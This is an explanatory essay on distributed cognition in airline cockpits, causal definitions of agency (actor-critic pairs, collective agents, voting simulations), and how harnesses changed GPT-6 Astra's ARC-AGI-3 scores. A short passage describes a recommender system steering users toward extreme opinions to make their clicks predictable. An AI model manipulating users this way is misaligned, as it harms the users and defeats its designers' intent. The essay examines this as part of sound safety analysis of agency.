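All these speeds rise with the aircraft's weight. Lift grows roughly with the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs grows with the square root of its weight. An aircraft that is 10% heavier has to fly about 5% faster. Its landing weight depends on the passengers, the cargo and the fuel it has burned, so the crew need new figures for each flight.

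### From the card to the runway

One pilot flies the aircraft. The other, the *pilot not flying*, talks to air traffic control, works through the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still have time to spare, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. The booklet usually has a card for every 2,000 pounds, and the nearest one is for 122,000. It lists these speeds in knots:

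| Wing setting | Minimum speed for manoeuvring | Landing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 | |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | |
| Slats out, flaps at 11° | 155 | |
| Slats out, flaps at 15° | 152 | |
| Slats out, flaps at 28° | 142 | 132 |
| Slats out, flaps at 40° | 137 | 128 |

The pilot not flying puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four black markers, called *speed bugs*, on its rim. For a landing with the flaps at 40°, the pilots slide the markers to 227, 177, 152 and 128. A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", is inside the instrument and shows the speed the crew have commanded, which the autothrottle can hold by adjusting the engines.

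The aircraft begins to slow ten to fifteen minutes later. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for the change and moves the handle to the matching label. They do the same for the later settings. On the final approach, each pilot compares the markers on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card.

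At 500 feet, the pilot not flying makes a call such as "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means the aircraft is four knots faster than intended and descending at 700 feet a minute. Once the flaps are in their final position, the pilot not flying also calls out the speed whenever it is more than five knots off. This takes no arithmetic because the base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the dial, so the speed is close enough if the needle points at any part of the base.

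### What the pilots don't have to remember

With the markers, the pilots only have to see whether the needle is near a marker, instead of remembering the speeds, reading the needle's position on the scale and comparing the numbers. They still have to hold each number in mind while setting its marker, and remember which wing setting goes with which part of the dial, since the dial has no labels for this. Experienced pilots may well remember the speeds too, but Hutchins had no evidence of how long or how accurately.

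Hutchins argues that a speed bug doesn't improve a pilot's memory, though people often call it a memory aid. It gives the pilot the easier task of judging distance on a dial, while the speed is stored outside the pilot's memory. He calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew create a record, keep it and later use it to organize their actions.

This is why Hutchins takes the cockpit as his *unit of analysis*, the system he sets out to explain. A complete theory of how one pilot remembers would leave out the card, the markers and the calls between the pilots, and much of the remembering depends on them. The larger unit is also easier to observe, because anyone in the cockpit can see where a marker is, while a psychologist has to infer what is in someone's memory.

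This approach is called *distributed cognition*. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) define the limits of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, not by where they are. This is close to the parity principle in the argument about Otto. But Andy Clark holds that an extended cognitive system is always centred on a biological organism. *Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012) describes his dispute with Hutchins, who gives more weight to the cultural practices that organize people's thinking. The cockpit fits Hutchins's view, because regulators and airlines prescribed nearly everything the two pilots do with the speeds.

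### Taking parts away

As with the cells of a tree, the removal test shows little if we take away one part of the cockpit at a time. If the crew lose the card, they can find the same figures in the operating manual. If the markers fall off one dial, the other dial still has its own. Without any markers, the pilots could write the speeds on paper. Either pilot could probably land the aircraft alone, with more work and less protection against mistakes.

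Removing every part that does the same job is more informative. Without the card, the manual, the markers and any other written record, the crew would have to rely during the busiest minutes of the flight on what they remembered about aircraft of roughly this weight. Without the pilots, nobody would call for the flaps or move the handle. The capability therefore depends on people and objects together, although Hutchins didn't measure how much worse a crew would do without the objects. The difference might be only a few more mistakes in thousands of landings, but that could still matter a great deal because a mistake can be fatal.

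The test can also include too much. It would count the power supply, because the instruments would fail without electricity. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, the philosopher of science Ronald Giere suggests a way to exclude such things, using the example of a particle accelerator in Indiana that runs on electricity from coal mined in the western United States. The physicists need the coal to get a result, but it doesn't influence which result they get, so a mine in Montana isn't part of the cognitive system. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be part of it, because the processing could influence the result.

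By this standard the speed card is part of the cockpit's system, because a different card would give different speeds. The electricity isn't part of it, just as the working woman's liver isn't part of what directs her earning. Giere is inclined to include things that affect the result even if nobody designed them to. The salmon bug, a marker on the dial, may be an example. Pilots use the width of its base as a ruler, but an engineer who wrote the specifications for the dial in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they don't state that width.

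### A wrong marker and a wrong card

Suppose the crew plan to land at 132 knots with the flaps at 28°, but one of them swaps two digits and enters 123 as the commanded speed. Hutchins thinks swapping digits is probably the most frequent error in reading the card. The autothrottle will now hold 123 knots as steadily as it would have held 132, though neither pilot has decided to fly more slowly. If we draw the boundary around the autothrottle, the engines and the aircraft's speed, a small change to the commanded speed has given this system a new target, so by the retargeting test that setting is where its goal is stored.

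If we include the crew in the system, the same change is only a mistake. The crew want to land safely, and 123 knots leaves them a smaller margin above a stall. If they notice the error, they will correct it, as Otto corrected the museum's address after walking to the wrong street. For this larger system, the commanded speed is a belief about how fast to fly. The black markers are similar, except that they affect the aircraft only through the pilots who read them.

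The crew's checks are good at catching a wrong marker on one dial, because it won't match the other dial or the card, but a wrong card is harder to catch. If the pilot not flying misreads 122,000 pounds as 112,000 and chooses the card for that weight, its speeds will be about 4% too low by the square-root rule, or between five and six knots at landing. Both pilots will copy these speeds, so the dials will match each other and the card. The pilot not flying will then measure deviations from the wrong speed, and may have none to report.

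To notice that the crew has chosen the wrong card, someone has to compare the weight printed on it with the weight on the fuel panel. The panel is only a few inches above the card's usual place, but the checklist item that Hutchins describes covers only the dials and the card. The redundancy in the later steps therefore offers little protection against this mistake.

Changing a pilot's mind, by contrast, can redirect the whole cockpit. With a few words, an air traffic controller can get the crew to break off the landing and go to another airport. The pilots will then use the same cards and markers for the new plan, and they won't try to return to the old one. But neither pilot holds the goal alone. If the pilot flying asked for a flap setting at a dangerous speed, the other would be expected to object before moving the handle.

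### Can a cockpit know its speed?

Hutchins sometimes goes further than saying that people and instruments share a task, and attributes mental processes to a whole team. His book *Cognition in the Wild* describes a navy team that works out its ship's position near land. Two sailors take the bearings of landmarks and report them by telephone to a third, who writes them down. A fourth draws the lines of sight on a chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, points out that Hutchins attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to this team as a whole, and that he means this literally.

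Giere accepts that such a team and its instruments form one cognitive system, but he thinks only the people in it know anything or have minds. His paper on the Hubble Space Telescope, *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), concludes that the agency in such systems "remains simply human agency as ordinarily conceived". His reason is partly about words. "Cognition" is mostly a specialists' term, and scientists can extend it if that helps their work. But although a person with a computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers, it would be odd to say that the pair had forgotten the answer or regretted forgetting it. Brown's *Science as socially distributed cognition* calls Giere's position the more cautious of two ways to understand distributed cognition.

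Krist Vaesen replies in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* that this position is unstable. He divides the telescope's work into four steps: capturing data, sending them to Earth, making them readable and turning them into knowledge. If only people can know things, the scientist performs the last step alone, but the whole system was supposed to produce the knowledge. It would be simpler to describe two systems, a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge, which is the traditional view Giere wanted to replace. Giere answered in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that he rejects the parity principle, and that scientific cognition can centre on people without being confined to them.

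Vaesen's argument is strong when the product is knowledge, but much weaker in a cockpit, where the product is a wing in the right shape at the right speed. No single step achieves that. One pilot chooses a card, both set the markers, one calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle. Vaesen notes that researchers devised distributed cognition for tasks that guide action, including the navigation of aircraft. We can therefore agree with him about the telescope and still think the ability to keep to safe speeds belongs to the crew and their equipment together.

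### Whose goal the cockpit serves

It doesn't follow that the cockpit wants anything. Blomberg tentatively suggests that one way to make sense of a group as an agent is to look for information that the system processes but that doesn't represent anything to any of its members. The cockpit has little of this, because the pilots read, set or say the weight, the card, the markers and the calls. Signals inside the autothrottle are an exception, but they help hold a speed that the crew have chosen and can see.

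A group can solve a problem that none of its members is trying to solve. In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) argue that some cognitive abilities belong to groups. One of their examples is a lawn between university buildings, where people tend to follow the tracks of earlier walkers. Under the right conditions, the tracks develop into a network that connects the buildings with close to the shortest possible total path length, although no walker intended this.

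Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), replies that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the result, not that the group is itself a further agent. This seems right for the cockpit, where the case for an extra agent is weaker than on the lawn. Both pilots want to land safely, and that already explains what they use the cards and markers for. Together, the pilots and their instruments can do something neither pilot can do alone, but the combined system has no goal beyond the pilots' own.

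Hollan and Hutchins claim that institutions may have goals that their individual members don't have. For example, an airline might write its procedures to save fuel, even though neither pilot cares about that. But such a goal would come from the airline or its managers, not from the way the pilots and instruments work together.

Responsibility for checking the speeds also lies with people. In a reply to the view that people and artifacts can share moral responsibility, Giere (2008) argues that an object does not become responsible for an outcome just because the outcome couldn't have happened without it. After a bad landing, an airline might redesign a confusing speed card, but the pilots still had a duty to check it. Blame is harder to assign when a machine does more of the steering, as in the lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot discussed below.

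## An actor and a critic: a causal test for when two parts form one agent

The two pilots in Hutchins's cockpit both want to land safely, so we can explain where the aircraft goes without adding a further agent. Some machines are harder to describe because they have two parts with different goals, and the machine as a whole pursues a third. To decide whether such a machine is one agent or two, we need a way to tell an agent from its surroundings.

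Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that Flint's definition of an optimizing system does not specify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment. They also doubt that retargetability can settle this, since interfering with almost any part of a system changes what happens.

They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. For example, a firm that tries to maximize profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

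This is the basis of the *adaptation test*, in which we change the consequences of actions and see whether the policy changes. On Flint's building site, this test picks out a different part from the retargeting test. If a new kind of mortar takes two days to set instead of one, the builders will wait longer before they put weight on a wall, but the blueprint, which holds the goal, will stay the same.

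### A mouse on ice

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

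0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it steps left, its chance is 0.30, so it should step right. If someone changes q to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will step left. The mouse should also step left if the cheese stays where it was but p falls to 0.25, because a mouse that steps left will then usually slide to the right. If both numbers change, stepping right is best again.

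Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variable. *Object variables* take a value in each trial, such as the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each object variable has a *mechanism variable*, which is the rule that produces its value. The mouse's policy produces its step, p governs its position, and q governs whether it finds cheese there. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial changes an object variable, while salting the ice before a long series of trials changes a mechanism variable.

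The adaptation test is about changes of the second kind, and the mouse needs enough trials to discover them. Otherwise it might keep stepping right only because it hasn't found out that the cheese has moved.

The experimenter varies one mechanism and watches whether a second one changes, while holding all the others fixed. The mouse's policy responds to both p and q. The ice is just as slippery wherever the cheese is, so the test gives no sign that the ice is an agent.

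Two further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. In one, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to be on either side. The mouse then stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means. In the other, the experimenter makes the mouse's step irrelevant to where it ends up. If its policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, the effects of stepping left or right could not be the reason. Kenton and colleagues count something as a decision only if it stops responding when its effects are removed in this way.

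The same reasoning can reveal influence that a designer meant to exclude. A system that recommends articles or videos might push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. An earlier proposal aimed to remove any incentive to change users' minds by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But engineers usually build such a model from records of users' past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the records would change, then the predicted clicks, and finally the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. A user model built by some other method might not have this problem.

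### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep turning it on whenever the room is cold, making the room even colder, so the thermostat fails the adaptation test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers pass the test together.

The same is true of many AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get more of it. Engineers often freeze the policy after training. If the buttons in a computer game then swap functions, the frozen policy will keep pressing the old ones, although training in the altered game would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.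 They think that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

This makes the boundary larger than many people would expect. By the same reasoning, natural selection would belong to the system that includes Flint's tree. We can ignore the tree's ancestors when predicting what it will do next week, but not when explaining why it has leaves.

Language models are a harder case, because their weights stay fixed in ordinary use and yet they don't behave like thermostats. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition from *Discovering Agents* but treat agency as a matter of degree, which they call *functional agency*. A system has it if it can produce actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They rate a thermostat as having no capacity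 to adapt, a robotic gripper that revises its policy after a failed grasp as having more, and a person who can abandon a whole strategy as having the most. They describe a language model's adaptation as *contextual*, because it adjusts its answers to the conversation so far.

When a command fails in Codex and the model tries another, the weights still turn any given text into output in the same way as before. The policy has changed if we define it as the way the system goes about the user's task, but not if we define it as the complete rule for turning text into output. Under the first definition, the scaffold helped cause the change by passing the error message to the model.

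### Two levers

An *actor-critic* system is a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each available action will bring. The actor takes the action with the highest estimate, the action changes the state of the world, and the new state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues give the two parts these scores to maximize:

actor's score: Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the action taken

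critic's score: W = −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward

The actor's score depends only on what the critic predicts, and the critic's score depends on how accurate its predictions are, so neither score is the reward. The critic scores the same for correctly predicting a reward of 1 as for correctly predicting a reward of 3.

Suppose there are two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives a reward of 3. An accurate critic estimates the rewards as 1 and 3, and the actor pulls the right lever. Then someone swaps the rewards.

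| Situation | Payoffs (left, right) | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice | Reward | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | right | 3 | 0 |
| After the swap, critic held fixed | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | right | 1 | −4 |
| After the swap, critic free to learn | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | left | 3 | 0 |

If the critic can't change, the actor keeps pulling the right lever. The pair now earns only 1, but the actor's score is still 3, the highest possible under the critic's estimates. The actor therefore doesn't respond to the payoffs themselves. If the critic can learn, its estimates change and the actor follows them to the left lever.

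Under the adaptation test, the actor and the critic are two agents, because the critic adapts to how actions lead to rewards and the actor adapts to the critic. Yet the pair behaves like a single agent trying to maximize reward.

This matters to anyone who checks the parts separately. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a puzzle about a plausible diagram of the system in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is machinery. According to a standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams, nothing in the system is trying to affect the world or the reward, because the critic is only trying to predict correctly. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong and trace the mistake to the diagram, which should show the actor as an agent too. They also suggest a less detailed diagram, in which one agent chooses actions to get reward, and call it an accurate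 description of the same system.

### When a coarse model is good enough

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarser diagram, and set out to supply one. Their larger worry is that simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. In their view, a group is a collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. They don't require the members to share intentions or think about one another.

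What counts as successful prediction here comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple model faithfully represents a more detailed one. It requires the two models to agree about what would happen if someone interfered with the system, as well as about what happens when nobody does. Let V stand for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the coarse one. A translation τ turns detailed values into coarse ones, and a second translation, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse ones. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed model if, for every change y that ω covers,

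P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

Changing the detailed system and then simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as simplifying the change first and then applying it to the coarse model. If the detailed system can settle in more than one way, the coarse model must allow the same possibilities. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed system.

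This framework defines an agent by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a standard of rationality. The usual standard is *best response*, which means choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility while everything else stays fixed.

Everything would satisfy this definition on its own. Suppose the rock in the pipe has a constant utility of 7, whatever happens. Nothing it could do would earn it more than lying still, so lying still is a best response. This description avoids false predictions only because it makes no predictions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions an older form of the same result, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

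Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but not every system whose utility is constant. A machine that switched to an arbitrary new rule whenever its surroundings changed would still qualify, since every rule would be a best response. The experiment in which the mouse's step made no difference is stricter, because the machine would keep switching rules even when its output had no effects, so Kenton and colleagues would not count that output as a decision.

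### What can and can't add up to an agent

Two results follow from these definitions. Proposition 16 gives conditions under which combining parts can't produce a non-trivial agent. Let S* be a decision in a coarse model that is a strong abstraction of a detailed one. Suppose that

- τ is one-to-one on the inputs to S*, so it never merges two different inputs into one; and
- every detailed mechanism that makes up S* is *independent*, meaning that it has the same setting s whatever the other mechanisms c are: F(c) = s for all c.

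Then S* is not a non-trivial agent. Parts that never adjust can't form a whole that does.

The first condition keeps us from mistaking a fixed rule for adaptation. A machine that always gives an umbrella to anyone who comes in wet and a sunhat to anyone who comes in dry is following a fixed rule. But if a coarse model records only that a customer came in, and not whether they were wet or dry, the machine will seem to change its policy when the climate gets wetter, because it gives the average customer more umbrellas.

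The proposition could be useful for safety because it lets an engineer rule out a collective agent by checking the parts. But its conditions are demanding, and many AI systems that people would want to check contain parts that learn or respond to one another.

The actor-critic pair is one of these, and Proposition 17 shows that it can be treated as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with two actions, 0 and 1, and two states of the world, also 0 and 1. Action a leads to state 1 with probability sₐ, and the chance of a reward is r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1. The critic's estimate for action a is

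qₐ = (1 − sₐ) × r₀ + sₐ × r₁

and the actor chooses action 1 if q₁ is at least as large as q₀. For example, if action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9, and the chances of reward are 0.1 and 0.5, then the estimates are 0.18 and 0.46. The actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap their chances of reward, the estimates become 0.42 and 0.14, and it chooses action 0.

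But qₐ is the expected reward from action a, so we can put the formula directly into the actor's rule and leave the critic out. This gives a coarse model with one agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The proof shows that this model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. The coarse agent responds to the payoffs because the critic's learning is now part of its policy.

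The coarse model has no variable for the critic, so ω doesn't cover changes to the critic. When we held the critic fixed in the lever example, the pair stopped pursuing reward, which the coarse model would not have predicted. The coarse model is the right one for predicting what the pair will aim at when the world changes, but an engineer who has to repair the pair or limit what it does still needs the detailed model.

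The second limit is the critic's accuracy. The model in Proposition 17 assumes that the critic's estimates are right for both actions, but the critic's score depends only on the action the actor takes. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 3 and the right lever gives 1, but the critic rates them at 0 and 1. The actor pulls the right lever and gets 1, as the critic predicted. The critic has a perfect score and the actor has the best score available to it, so the pair never discovers the better lever. In practice, the pair pursues reward reliably only if the actor sometimes tries an action that looks worse.

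### Sharing a goal is not enough

Kenton and colleagues consider a game in which a robot helps a person and can learn her preferences only by watching what she does. Their method groups decisions by the utility they serve, and the person and the robot have the same utility, so it assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and leave correcting it to future work, although a person and a robot with the same goal might seem a much clearer case of a single agent than an actor and a critic.

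Jørgensen and colleagues show that the reverse problem can also arise. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, both receive 2 if they both choose 1, and neither receives anything if their choices differ. Similarly, two friends who have lost each other in a crowd could meet at the station or at a café they like better. If each expects the other to go to the station, neither gains by going to the café alone, so they may both end up at the station. A single agent controlling both would always send them to the café. The detailed model, with two agents, has two stable outcomes and the coarse model, with one agent, has only one, so the friends are not a collective agent by this standard.

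The two friends would form one agent if they reasoned differently. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality*, each friend chooses assuming the other will adjust to that choice. Both then go to the café, and the single-agent model is correct. Pilots can get a similar result by talking to each other, which is one purpose of the calls in Hutchins's cockpit.

Whether parts form one agent depends on how they respond to each other and to the world, and their goals alone don't determine it. The actor and the critic count as one agent despite having different goals, while the two friends may not, even though they have the same goal.

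### Five countries and a thousand voters

People often speak of countries as agents, for example when they say that one country wants something that another opposes. Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well this works in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is

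a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

The first term is the benefit of polluting, and the others are the costs of local and worldwide pollution. a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The experimenters then reduced a by various amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute.

The coarse model ignores the citizens and gives each country a utility of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. A country that maximizes this utility will choose

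q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

so it pollutes less when the total is higher. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in A/B. This is the translation ω from the definition of abstraction. The experimenters then compared the model's predictions in 500 new cases with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change in preferences.

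They did this for three voting methods. In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Median voting uses the middle vote. Under a *random dictator*, one citizen chosen at random decides for everyone.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Difference |
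|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG voting, each country has an exact utility of its own by construction, because the sum of many utilities of this form has the same form. The success there is therefore not a discovery about countries, and the remaining error must come from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the middle vote would behave like a single agent's choice.

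Even there, the comparison is lenient. The baseline leaves out the taxes and campaigns, so almost any model that included them would probably beat it. A better baseline would be a network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences without treating countries as agents. The simulation shows that the agent model works well under median voting, but not that it works better than a model without agents.

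The random dictator fails because no fixed utility describes the country over time and, before the draw, nobody can predict the result well. In any single vote, the country acts exactly like an agent, the citizen whose name was drawn, but the next vote may bring a citizen with quite different preferences.

Random dictatorship also does badly in another theory of composite agents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, where a higher probability also means a stronger preference. They ask whether every member of a group can gain from joining it. If the group averages its members' probabilities, which they compare to a random dictatorship, it can never make some members better off without making others worse off. If it instead multiplies the probabilities, each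 raised to a power that reflects the member's weight, everyone can gain, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. Whether every member gains is a separate question from whether the group is an agent. A country that votes by VCG may act as one agent even if many of its citizens would prefer to live under another country's policy.

### A matter of perspective?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that all these results depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines how the thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. Three different models of this situation are all valid. If a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, making the thermometer becomes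 the decision. If it leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites this dependence to support its broader claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The claim also applies to adaptation. A fixed policy produces different actions in different situations, which one observer may call adapting, while another points out that the policy always responds to the same situation in the same way. The same disagreement arose over the language model with frozen weights. The paper presents its argument as philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

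Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose to look instead at how the system processes information internally. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system can have a memory, but its rules for transforming information stay fixed. A Class III system's own past activity changes those rules. Kagan and colleagues think that only a Class III system can be an agent, which rules out a thermostat.

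We still need a frame when we look inside a system. An actor that always takes the action with the highest estimate follows a fixed rule, so it can't be Class III on its own, but the actor and a critic that learns can be Class III together. The result depends on the boundary, just as it did in the adaptation test. Even a thermostat is hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats under Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineers' name for on/off control. They may be thinking of a device that remembers whether it is already on, but then the class depends on whether we count that memory as part of how the device works.

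Still, the objection is right that if the choice of frame were completely arbitrary, there would be no point in asking whether the actor and the critic are one agent or two. But a measurement can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other.

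Causal abstraction gives a conversion of this kind for some boundaries. We can use it to check whether a description of the pair and a description of its parts agree about what would happen if the payoffs changed. It can also show that a description is wrong. For example, a model that treats the two friends in the crowd as a single agent predicts that they will always meet at the café, but sometimes they will both be at the station.

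## One model in two harnesses: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A language model's test score depends on the software around the model. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The same day ARC Prize, a nonprofit that writes tests for AI, published Astra's results on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. It had run the same model in two different sets of surrounding software, which it calls *harnesses*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Anyone who wants to know how good Astra is at these games has to decide whether to count the harness as part of the model.

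### Games without instructions

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, which ARC Prize wrote to test how efficiently an AI system learns something new. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player sees the grid and presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters or numbers and avoid conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic rule, and later levels combine several rules.

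ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and calls this set *semi-private*, because it has to send the games to the companies' servers. The remaining 55 are for a competition.

The score measures how few actions the player needs. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions that people took, h, by the number the model took, a, and squares the result:

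level score = (h ÷ a)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes. To limit the effect of a lucky shortcut, the ratio h ÷ a can't go above 1.15. (The paper gives 115% as the highest score for a level, but squaring 1.15, as its formula requires, gives 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so the weights add up to 15. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

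(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, and the overall result is the average over all games. ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so finishing just before that limit earns about 4% for that level.

### What each harness keeps

In the *Standard harness*, one turn goes roughly as follows:

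1. The software sends the model the current grid as text, along with a short prompt. The prompt says that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.
2. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply that names an action.
3. The software passes the action to the game and collects the new grid. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, it asks again if a reply in the structured format is invalid.
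4. The software adds the reply and the new grid to the conversation, leaves out the private reasoning, and starts the next turn.

The model therefore loses anything it worked out but didn't write in its reply. Astra compensated by writing dense notes in its own shorthand. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations. For Astra, the harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also *compacts* the conversation into a shorter version when it gets too long, as Codex does.

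OpenAI had made the case for both features about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had done surprisingly badly on the games. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that it had to work out each game afresh at every turn, because it had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The official harness at that time also discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for at most 42 grids, while a person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one of the public games.

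With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It spent less time thinking before each action and was better at following a strategy.

Sol's new score is not comparable with the official results because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for its official leaderboard. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is based on comparing Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the official 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on a different set. Correcting for the difference between the sets is hard because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy.

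### Six levels of effort

Astra has a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize tried six levels of it in each harness, using the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
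| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. For games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and took less than a third of the time.

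Runs with more reasoning effort generally cost less. Every extra turn sends the model a long conversation again, so working out a game sooner can save more on turns than the additional reasoning tokens cost.

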